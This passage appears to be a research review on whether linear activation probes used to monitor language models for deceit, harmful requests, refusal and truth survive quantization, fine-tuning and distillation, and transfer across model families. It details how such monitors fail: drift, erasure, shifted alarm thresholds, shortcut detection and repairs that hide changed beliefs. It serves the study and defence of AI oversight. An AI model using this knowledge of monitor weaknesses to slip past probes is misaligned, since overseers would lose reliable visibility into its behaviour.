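A deceit probe has an AUC of 1.0 on the first model. On the second, no probe can do better than 0.5, because the activations contain no information about deceit. Even if topic were only 3 or −3, CKA would still be 0.988. Deceit probably accounts for little of the variation in a language model's activations, since texts also differ in topic, style and length. In the simulations of *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), shared variation irrelevant to the task likewise came to dominate the RSA score.

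Another measure would not necessarily help. The Procrustes distance is stricter than CKA in one respect. Harvey and colleagues prove that if it is small, the average difference between decoders must also be small, while the reverse doesn't always hold. But this result, too, applies only to the average. In the example with topics of 10 and −10, the mismatch after the best rotation is only about 1% of the activations' total squared size.

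A low score doesn't rule out a successful transfer either. Two models could both encode topic and deceit, but the first could vary ten times as much along the topic axis as along the deceit axis, while the second does the reverse. Their CKA would be only 0.02, even though a map that stretches one axis and shrinks the other would transfer any probe without loss.

A high CKA score justifies expecting decoders to agree on average, on inputs like those tested, and mostly for the properties that vary most. It doesn't justify expecting decoders for deceit to agree. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers interested in a particular property could compute the agreement for that property instead of the average. For deceit, this requires texts already labelled as honest or deceptive, and a developer who has them can test the transferred probe directly.

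## Do probes survive updates to the model they were trained on?

In 2026, several researchers tested old probes directly on new models, mostly updated versions of the model the probe was trained on. A frozen probe should be most likely to work on these, since an updated model may keep the original's coordinates. The results differ widely on how often frozen probes fail. They agree more that the information a probe needs usually survives the update, and that a probe can still rank texts well even when its alarm threshold has become useless.

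### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests a model should refuse. The refusal probes used XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones containing the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?"

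For each property, Duan recorded activations at the last token of the prompt in six layers and trained five probes per layer on different samples of the training prompts. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and applied the probes unchanged. Five of the updates were forms of quantization. Three each added a low-rank adapter, trained on general instructions, on refusing unsafe requests or on removing personal information from text. Three more merged these adapters into the model's weights. The last used QLoRA to train a safety adapter on a quantized model.

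Three kinds of quantized model were not available for Gemma. This left 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and training sample. Duan counted an AUC drop of at least 0.05 as large and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
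| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Engineers design quantization to preserve a model's outputs, and in these tests it also left the activations nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. The probes failed in almost exactly the same way whether the adapter was kept separate or merged into the model, so the change in the weights caused the failures, not the way the software applied it.

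The percentages are less exact than they look because the five probes in each group shared most of their training data, neighbouring layers hold similar information, and there were only two models. However, Duan trained the safety adapter three times from different random starts, and the median loss varied by at most 0.024.

The property being probed mattered about as much as the update. Across all twelve updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57.1% of cells, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal. These averages include the quantized models, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops. Without those models, probes for personal information had large drops in at least 82% of cells, and probes for refusal in at most 12%.

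Part of the damage to the privacy probes may have occurred because fine-tuning targeted the behaviour they monitor, since two of the seven updates trained the model on texts containing personal information. But safety training also targets the behaviour that refusal probes monitor, and it left those probes comparatively stable. Duan suggests that the privacy probes rely on a narrow detail of the text, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad distinction such as harmfulness. Similarly, brain decoders for broad categories transfer between people better than decoders for fine distinctions.

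Duan could partly predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the probe's original accuracy and the layer. A developer able to recheck 30% of cells would have found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following these predictions than by using simpler methods. The predictions were hardly better than simple averages for a model that was not in the predictor's training data, which limits their use on a new product.

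### Drift and erasure

A frozen probe can fail because the updated model encodes the property along a different direction (drift) or because its activations no longer contain the property in a form any linear probe can read (erasure). Refitting the probe helps distinguish the two. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations and regained a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC.

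Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by fitting an alignment map from the new activations to the old ones on the same prompts. For each combination of model, update and layer, a single map worked for all four properties. Of the 216 cells in this experiment, 105 needed no repair, and the maps repaired the other 111.

A repair counted as successful if the probe regained half of its lost AUC or exceeded 0.70. Typical results were much better than this lenient standard required. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the best maps brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the readings worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

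This is good evidence that adapters mostly cause drift, but the effects of heavier training may be harder to undo. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a concurrent study that carried probes through the main stages of post-training in two other models. Alignment without labels closed much of the gap, but in some cases it did worse than refitting the probe or even leaving it unchanged.

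Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, produced both drift and erasure in small language models. When training simply continued, frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations fully restored them. This worked in all nine cases tested, including pairs of networks trained from different random weights.

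Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required a map that also changed distances, with a correction of rank 16 to 64. Only one of the three maps that Dingeto analysed this way connected two checkpoints of the same network, so "half" is a rough figure. Still, the result suggests that training does more than rotate the representations, and that a Procrustes map may leave part of the drift uncorrected.

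Dingeto observed erasure after training the model to bring its activations closer to reconstructions made from written descriptions of those activations. New probes trained on the updated model were also less accurate, so no alignment map could have helped. The model predicted text as well as before, so a developer who checked only its ordinary performance would not have noticed the erasure.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports a less clear result for reinforcement learning. It followed a version of Olmo-3-7B through 2,400 steps of training on coding problems. Each prompt assigned a task to each of several named entities and then asked for one entity's task, which the probe had to identify from the activation. The accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only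 to 0.792.

Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's experiment. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the two figures don't divide the loss into drift and erasure. A refitted probe can also do worse because the information has become harder to extract with a linear classifier. In another of their tests on the same model, refitted probes showed no clear decline. The model's own answers did get worse, from 59% correct to 51% on prompts with ten entities, so it may have kept track of the assignments less well.

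### Why a rotated direction can still work

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage to probes from what look like larger updates. The experiment used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each base model's developer had made a chat model from it, and DeepSeek had made a distilled reasoning model by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's larger model R1.

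Tsatsos trained probes on the base models to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, and always tested them on types of prompt missing from the training data. Compared with the base models, the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one rotated by about 30° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. The probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. On the distilled and chat models, without retraining, their AUCs changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from another collection, OR-Bench.

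Part of the explanation is that a rotation of 30° costs little. Suppose the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, and let d be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the activations also form round clouds, with the same spread in every direction, a probe that points at an angle θ from the best direction keeps a share cos θ of the distance d.

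In the distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B, the direction had turned by 31.2°, and a newly trained probe reached an AUC of 0.923, which corresponds to a d of about 2.02. Multiplying this d by the cosine of 31.2° (0.855) gives an expected d of 1.72 for the frozen probe, or an AUC of 0.889. This is only 0.01 below the probe's AUC of 0.899 on the base model, because the distilled model separates the two classes better. The frozen probe actually reached 0.903.

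Real activations don't form round clouds, so the cosine can understate how well a frozen probe still works. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. In the base model, unsafe prompts average 2 higher than safe ones on the first number and the same on the second, so the probe uses only the first. In the successor, unsafe prompts still average 2 higher on the first number, but they also average 1.2 higher on the second. The direction between the averages has turned by 31°, but the gap in the frozen probe's output is still 2.

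How much the frozen probe misses depends on how noisy the second number is. If both numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a new probe can combine them to reach a distance of √(2² + 1.2²) = 2.33. The frozen probe keeps 2/2.33, or 86%, of that distance, which is the cosine of the angle. If the second number has a standard deviation of 3 instead, the best possible probe reaches only √(2² + 0.4²) = 2.04, so the frozen probe keeps 98% even though the angle is the same.

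The probes that Tsatsos transferred to distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the available distance, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosines. This is only suggestive, because there were four models and the chat models gave mixed results, some below the prediction. Tsatsos also measured directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and found that distillation generally turned them by similar amounts. The angle poorly predicted whether a probe still worked, so developers should test the probe itself.

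### Surviving for the wrong reason

A probe can also survive an update because it relies on something simple that the update doesn't affect. Tsatsos checked for this with a text-only baseline, a classifier given only the characters of the prompt. On XSTest, the baseline reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes. On OR-Bench, it reached 0.640, while the base models' probes ranged from 0.669 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.840. Access to Llama's activations therefore added only 0.03.

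OR-Bench includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they partly detect an alarming tone. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the dangerous-sounding requests. A user would notice that increase, even though the AUCs hardly changed.

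### How far the two studies conflict

Duan's most stable probes and Tsatsos's probes both use XSTest, and the two studies mostly agree on those prompts. Duan's refusal probes lost a median of only 0.005 in AUC. Duan's worst losses were in properties that Tsatsos did not test, above all personal information. The studies still conflict on harmful requests, because Duan's harmfulness probes, which were trained on another dataset, had large drops in more than a third of cells.

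The amount of training doesn't explain this. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on 800,000 samples, as was done for Tsatsos's distilled models, should change the model more than training a rank-16 adapter does, yet the probes held up better on the distilled models.

The choice of token may matter more. Duan formatted the prompts as chat messages and read only the last token, which in most chat formats belongs to a marker after the user's text. Tsatsos used raw text and averaged the activations of the last eight tokens, which keeps the reading within the user's words and reduces noise somewhat. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a reason to think the token's position matters. Laubrock asked models whether a text was written by a human or an AI, and swapped activations between checkpoints from before and after post-training. From the middle layers onward, the effect of post-training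 transferred with the activations after the text but not with those within it. If the same is true of harmful requests, Duan's probes read activations at the position that training changes most.

In one of Duan's checks, however, which covered twelve cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. So the last token of the prompt is not an unusually fragile place to probe, though the check didn't include probes that average over the user's text.

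The studies also chose layers differently. Duan counted six fixed layers, however well each worked, while Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best on the training prompts. This difference probably explains little for XSTest, because a simpler probe that Tsatsos tried at every layer lost at most 0.030.

Finally, Tsatsos averaged over eight groups of prompts, which can hide failures in individual groups. With the layer fixed in advance, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.019 on average after distillation, but it lost 0.125 on questions about historical events and 0.062 on questions about privacy. Both would count as large drops by Duan's definition. A developer who cares about one kind of request should test that kind separately.

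### Probes reused during pretraining

Some probes still work after far more training than a fine-tune involves. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) wanted to track a model's progress without making it answer thousands of test questions at every checkpoint. Their probe reads the model's activations on a question and predicts whether the model would answer correctly. A probe trained on OLMo-3-7B after 200,000 steps had an average AUC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one, more than 1.2 million steps later. For a probe trained on Apertus-8B at 400,000 steps, the average AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the end of pretraining.

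The successful probe was a small neural network that read every layer, so its success is not evidence that linear probes last. A linear version reached an average AUC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint it was trained on. The AUC of a third design, based on a low-rank adapter, fell from 0.67 at 200,000 steps to 0.57 at the last checkpoint.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success to a stable relation between activations and correct answers. A simpler explanation is that questions that are hard for an early checkpoint are often hard for a later one, so a probe can do well by detecting hard questions. One of their tests fits this explanation. When they added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, its actual average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's predicted average fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe missed most of the decline, although it still separated questions the damaged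 model was likelier to get right from the others, with an AUC of 0.76.

### When the update changes a belief

Fine-tuning can change what a model represents as true, and a good truth probe should then give a different reading. A change in a probe's readings is therefore not always an error, although we have treated it as one so far.

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about an invented company and its AI system. The training made the models treat these inventions as real, as intended, but it also made them worse at telling fact from fiction elsewhere. Qwen3-14B's answers put the chance that Harry Potter is real at 1% before the training and 55% after it. The paper proposes a gentler method called grafting, which trains an adapter on the base model and then adds it to the chat model. With grafting,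 the figure was 25%.

The team also trained truth probes on the unmodified model, using statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. Without retraining them, they applied these probes to statements about whether people, places, companies and objects exist. On the original Qwen3-14B, the probes separated real from fictional or made-up entities with an AUC of 0.84. The AUC fell to 0.75 after grafting and 0.65 after ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3.3-70B, it stayed between 0.82 and 0.84.

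Drift could have caused the fall in Qwen3-14B, so the researchers tested the same frozen probes on the unrelated true and false statements. After ordinary fine-tuning, the AUC was still about 0.97 or higher when the statements appeared as plain text, but it fell from about 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.90 when they appeared in a chat format. There was some drift, but the probes' performance fell more on the question of what exists, where the model's answers had also changed, so a change of belief probably explains part of the difference.

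However, fictional and made-up entities came to seem more real in the model's answers, while the main change in the probes' readings was that the average probability of real entities being real fell from 76% to 60%. It is therefore risky to treat the frozen probe as a direct measure of the new beliefs.

### What a repair can hide

Refitting a probe can hide a change in the model's beliefs because the labels record what is true in the world, not what the model believes. If "Harry Potter exists" is labeled "false", training can select any direction that scores it as false, including one unrelated to what the updated model believes. A refitted probe's high score therefore shows that a property is still decodable, but not that the model still treats it as it did before.

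An alignment map uses no labels, but it can hide the same change. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 if the model represents a statement as true and −1 if it represents it as false. The second number is 1 if the statement is about Harry Potter and 0 otherwise. The old model's activation for "Harry Potter exists" is (−1, 1). The updated model represents the statement as true, so the activation becomes (1, 1), while activations for statements on other subjects stay the same.

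Now a developer fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. The map that turns (x, y) into (x − 2y, y) fits perfectly. It doesn't change the activations for statements on other subjects, but it moves (1, 1) back to (−1, 1). The old probe therefore scores "Harry Potter exists" as false again, and the repaired monitor presents the old model's belief as the new model's.

A map that only rotates couldn't do this, because the update changed the distances between statements. But Dingeto's results suggest that rotation corrects only part of ordinary drift. A developer therefore has to choose between a strict map that leaves some drift and a flexible one that may remove real changes.

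One precaution is to fit the map on texts the update should not have affected, then test it on texts the update might have affected. If the mapped readings are normal on unrelated facts but still differ on Harry Potter, drift is a less likely explanation. It is hard to know which texts are unrelated, because a developer training a model on documents about an invented company would not expect the model to start representing Harry Potter as real. The texts used for fitting must also vary in the property the probe measures, for the reasons discussed for hyperalignment, so the developer can't leave out everything that involves truth.

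Label-free repair also requires the old model or its stored activations, and both versions must process the same texts so that each new activation has an old one to match. A company that updates its own model can usually arrange this, but an outside auditor with access only to the current version can't, and would need labelled examples to train a new probe.

### Ranking and alarm thresholds

Most of these results are AUCs, which don't measure how a monitor performs at a fixed alarm threshold. Shire and Kim tested what happens when a developer keeps the same threshold after updating the model. They set the threshold so that a probe for harmful requests flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released update. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates.

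In ten of the tests, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell to half or less. In the worst case, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would then get about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and under Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes would have counted as damaged.

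This can happen because an update may shift all the scores together. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so 1% of them exceed it. If the update raises the scores of all prompts, harmless and harmful, by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. The ranking of the prompts doesn't change, so neither does the AUC.

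Ranking can also get worse among the highest-scoring cases, which matter most for monitoring. Duan measured the share of positive cases each probe caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of negative ones. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the share caught fell by 10 percentage points. AUC averages over all thresholds, most of which would flag far too many harmless prompts to be usable.

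Alignment maps don't reliably fix the threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, the maps preserved the AUC, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with maps fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 of the 27 with Procrustes maps. A likely reason is that ridge regression shrinks whatever it can't predict, which changes the spread of the scores but leaves their order mostly intact.

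Resetting the monitor's threshold is simpler and worked better. The developer keeps a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the updated model, and moves the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceed. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. The developer still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure how many harmful requests the monitor catches after the update.

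The stored prompts also have to resemble the prompts users send. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even though the model had not been updated.

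## Can a probe be carried to an unrelated model?

The updated models in those tests all started from the weights of the model the probe was trained on. A frozen probe can fail completely when moved to an unrelated model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have the same number of layers and the same activation size, so the probes could run unchanged, but they did no better than guessing.

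### Truth scores within and across lineages

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared models one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. For each head, the team trained a linear probe on the head's output at the last token of an answer to distinguish answers supported by an accompanying text or picture from hallucinated ones. The head's "Truth Score" is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

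Fine-tuned models had much the same pattern of scores as their base models, with correlations from about 0.77 to 0.98 when the team used the same dataset for both. In a harder test, the team gave Vicuna-7B text and two of its descendants pictures, and their scores still correlated at 0.51 to 0.64. The scores of Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B correlated at only 0.04 to 0.08. Fine-tuning also changed the attention weights very little. By the team's measure, the average difference was 0.03 within the Vicuna lineage and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

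Correlated Truth Scores don't show that a probe trained on one model would work on another. A Truth Score measures how well a newly trained probe does on a head, but not which direction the probe uses. Two heads could both score 80% with probes pointing in opposite directions, and either probe would then be right only 20% of the time on the other head. The near-zero correlation between Vicuna and Mistral is also hard to interpret, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so both models could have equally informative heads under different numbers.

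Choi and colleagues also rotated Vicuna's probes with a Procrustes map, applied them to Mistral's heads and compared the resulting scores with Mistral's own. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31, well below the level within a lineage. They conclude that the two families partly share this information but encode it in different coordinates. However, they fitted the rotation to Mistral's own truth probes, so some of the improvement may come from the fitting itself, and a developer who already had those probes would not need Vicuna's.

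### Fitting a map on unlabelled text

A more useful map needs only texts that both models have read. Let h_A and h_B be the two models' activations for the same text, and fit a matrix M and a constant vector b so that h_A ≈ Mh_B + b. The score of model A's probe is then approximately

w·h_A ≈ w·(Mh_B + b) = (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b.

Mᵀw is therefore a probe for model B, and it has the right number of weights even if the two models' activations differ in length.

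Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps of this kind between two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They trained a map in each direction, with a penalty if the two maps did not undo each other. When they applied a probe from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to mapped activations from the 160-million-parameter one, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. They also transferred sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. These worked less well than autoencoders trained on the larger model, but starting from them cut the computation for training new ones by 30% to 50%.

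Models of different sizes cannot start from the same weights, so these results are not limited to models that share a lineage. But the models in each pair share a design and training data, which makes them much easier to match than unrelated models. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) report that transfer failed on a harder task, even between Pythia models. They translated activations from a model of one size and inserted them into a model of another size while the second model worked on questions that take several steps of reasoning.

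*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used ridge regression to map between three models from different companies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Probes for the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review were carried in all six directions, and they kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. Those probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so the carried probes had AUCs of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. The loss looks bigger when measured by the distance d between the two classes, since the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it.

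Such maps connect one layer to one other layer, which may be too rigid. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) predict each target layer from a mixture of all the source layers, with weights recomputed for every input. They tested 42 pairs from seven models in three families. For models of similar size, the mapped activation was closest to that of the right prompt 83.3% of the time, compared with 72.7% when they paired layers at the same relative depth. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, so the layer a probe reads may have no single counterpart in another model. They also report that a hallucination probe transferred better with the learned mixture.

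### One space for many models

Connecting every pair of ten models in both directions would take 90 maps. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) instead connects each model once to a shared space, in four steps.

1. Match positions in the text. Tokenizers split the same text differently, so the team cuts each text only where every model's tokenizer ends a token. The activation at that token, taken halfway up the stack, then reflects exactly the same words in each model.

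2. Whiten the activations. The team subtracts each coordinate's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and multiplies by a matrix that removes most of the correlation between coordinates. Without this step, a few directions with large values could dominate the match.

3. Add a linear encoder and a linear decoder for each model. The encoder turns an activation into 3,072 numbers in the shared space, and the decoder turns them back. Two small non-linear networks, one for encoding and one for decoding, are the same for all models.

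4. Train everything except the language models with three losses:

L = L_self + L_cross + 0.1 L_contrast.

L_self measures the error when a model's own decoder reconstructs its activation. L_cross measures the error when one model's activation goes through its encoder and a second model's decoder to predict the second model's activation for the same text. L_contrast is low when the shared vectors for one text are more similar across models than those for different texts. The reconstruction losses, L_self and L_cross, keep the encoders from discarding information to make the shared vectors similar.

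Kim and colleagues trained the shared space on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They then froze it and added OLMo-2-7B by fitting only a new encoder and decoder. OLMo's vectors in that space had to match the average of the other four models' vectors for the same unlabelled text. About 10,000 text positions were enough for a close match.

The team trained one probe for each of nine properties, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, on labelled examples pooled from the four models. These probes had an average AUC of 0.966 on those models, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each. On OLMo, which had supplied no labelled examples, the average was 0.959. One probe, for a test of social bias, did clearly worse on OLMo, scoring 0.853 compared with 0.956 to 0.988 on the original models. Kim and colleagues also used the space to connect a verbalizer to models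 it was not built for.

All five models had first passed a compatibility test. The team fitted a ridge map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine other models, then checked how often the mapped activation was closer to the activation for the correct text than to any other in a set of 4,096 texts. Four models scored between 98.6% and 99.6%. The other five, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, scored between 0.1% and 4.7%, and the team left them out.

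The figure of 0.959 is therefore for a model already known to match Llama closely, and more candidates failed the test than passed. Kim and colleagues claim only that compatible models can share a space. Ten more models later joined the space, but all came from the same families as the original four. The test is still useful to developers because it needs no labels and can rule out a hopeless transfer in advance.

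A model that fails the test may still represent the same things. Sadeghi and Becker carried probes to and from a larger Gemma 3 model, and Bakker and Louizos eventually succeeded with Mistral-7B. A linear probe needs the models to match along only one direction, whereas picking one text out of 4,096 requires a match along many. The gap between 4.7% and 98.6% also looks more like a technical obstacle than a gradual difference in content. For example, a few extreme activation values might distort the map.

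### Using anchor texts instead of a map

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. They give both models the same few hundred anchor texts and describe every new activation by its angles to the anchors' activations. If h is the new activation and aᵢ is the activation for anchor i, the probe receives

rᵢ = arccos(h·aᵢ / (‖h‖‖aᵢ‖)).

Rotating a model's axes doesn't change these angles, and each model yields one number per anchor regardless of the length of its activations. The researchers join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models.

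They held out each model in turn and used the probe that worked best among the remaining models. The table gives average AUCs, except in the last row, which covers a single model from outside the group.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the target | Carried from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option in an MMLU exam question | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option in a TruthfulQA question | 0.891 | 0.731 |
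| Unsafe reply to a BeaverTails prompt | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply to a Toxic-chat prompt | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The same, on GPT-OSS-20B | 0.785–0.787 | 0.524–0.531 |

The maths probes average a model's activations over the first 128 tokens of its solution and predict whether the finished solution will be right. They transferred well among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Bakker and Louizos then chose a probe using only those four models and applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The probe was barely better than guessing, whether they had trained it on 1,000 or 2,000 examples.

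Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself did nearly as well as those trained on the other models, so its activations did contain the information. The anchors also worked for another property, since carried probes for the correct answers to multiple-choice questions had an average AUC of 0.944 on GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS was the only model in the maths test that sends each token through a selection of "expert" subnetworks, but Bakker and Louizos cannot tell whether this caused the failure. Successful transfer for one property therefore does not guarantee transfer for another on the same model. A developer without labelled solutions from GPT-OSS would have had no warning of the failure, because the carried probe would still have produced a score for each solution.

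### A deception probe across families

Unlike the probes above, those in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) were for detecting lies. Nyoma represented each answer by its cosine similarities to 48 neutral anchor prompts at a single layer. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, and the data were honest answers and lies about 24 facts. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.933.

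The honest prompts were short questions, while the prompts for lies set up a role-playing game that required a false answer. A probe could therefore have succeeded by recognising the game. To test this, Nyoma trained probes on one game, either role-play or bluffing, and tested them on the other. When both the game and the model changed, the average AUC was 0.821. This suggests the probes were not recognising only one template, but both games asked for a falsehood, so the probes could still have been detecting that instruction.

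The prompts for lies were also longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have detected length instead of lying. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to equal length, the AUC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed, with the AUC from Qwen to Phi-3 dropping from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, and Nyoma could not determine whether the original success had depended on length or the padding had disrupted a probe that worked.

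After controlling for length, the only remaining evidence that model families share a deception signature comes from one pair of small models that were told to lie.

### What both models get from the text

A model's activations contain a lot of information about the text it has just processed, including the text's topic, style and length. When two models process the same text, a probe carried from one to the other can succeed by detecting any of these properties.

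Suppose a researcher runs model A's probe on unlabelled texts and trains a linear model to predict its scores from model B's activations. With ridge regression and the same penalty as the linear map M, the resulting weights are exactly Mᵀw, the weights of the carried probe. Carrying a probe to B is therefore the same as training a probe on B to reproduce the scores of A's probe on the same texts, including the effects of any shortcuts A's probe uses.

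The test texts in the shared-space experiment made such shortcuts possible. The toxicity probe had to distinguish toxic online comments from news articles, and the maths probe had to distinguish school maths problems from exam questions on other subjects. The comparisons were harder for refusal, sentiment, emotion and bias, where both kinds of text came from the same dataset. The probes still transferred well on these four properties, with an average AUC of 0.914 on OLMo, compared with 0.995 on the other five.

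Kim and colleagues also trained a text-only classifier, as a baseline, to identify which of the nine test sets a text came from using its words and word pairs. It was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing and at least 94% for the shared probe. The classifier had fewer training examples than the probe, so the gap may exaggerate how much the activations add. Tsatsos recommends running a text-only baseline alongside every probe, including on at least one dataset the probe was not trained on.

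This baseline is still needed when a probe transfers successfully. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of a model's written answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Labelling answers as correct by rough rules also gave the probes a signal that survived the study's transfer controls. The study avoided this problem with a task about an ant moving on a grid. The wrong answers were the true endpoints of other paths, so an answer could not be identified as wrong from its content alone, and a classifier that saw only the answer scored exactly 0.5. Probes scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on long ones. Carrying a probe between models on a task like this would be a much stricter test.

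Researchers can also remove the shared wording. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used models that were each trained on a single language, and fitted one rotation between their activations, using translated sentences. Inserting a rotated activation from the English model into the German one shifted its prediction towards the intended capital city in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own activations and about 50% for random ones. Shared wording cannot explain this, since the models were trained on different languages. But both were trained on text about the same countries, so the result shows a shared representation of what a text is about rather than a shared belief.

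A map fitted on honest and deceptive examples may learn a correspondence that holds only for that dataset. Sadeghi and Becker instead fitted theirs on 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia, without using the TruthfulQA answers or the reviews. The directions the probes needed must have varied enough in ordinary prose for the map to capture them. Fitting on unrelated text does not help if the original probe had learned to detect a habit of phrasing, because Wikipedia sentences vary in phrasing too, so the map can carry that over as well.

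### When the two models disagree

The most direct way to separate shared content from shared input is to find texts on which the two models differ. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in an activation into public information about the question and private information about the model's own state. It uses one model's activations on a question to predict whether another model will answer it correctly. If these predictions are as accurate as those from the answering model's own activations, the probe may be detecting only how hard the question is.

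A carried probe can get a high overall score even if it only reports what the original model knows. Suppose two models each know the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions, and on 800 of the 1,000, either both models know the answer or neither does. Such a probe would be right about the new model 80% of the time, but wrong on all 200 questions where the models differ.

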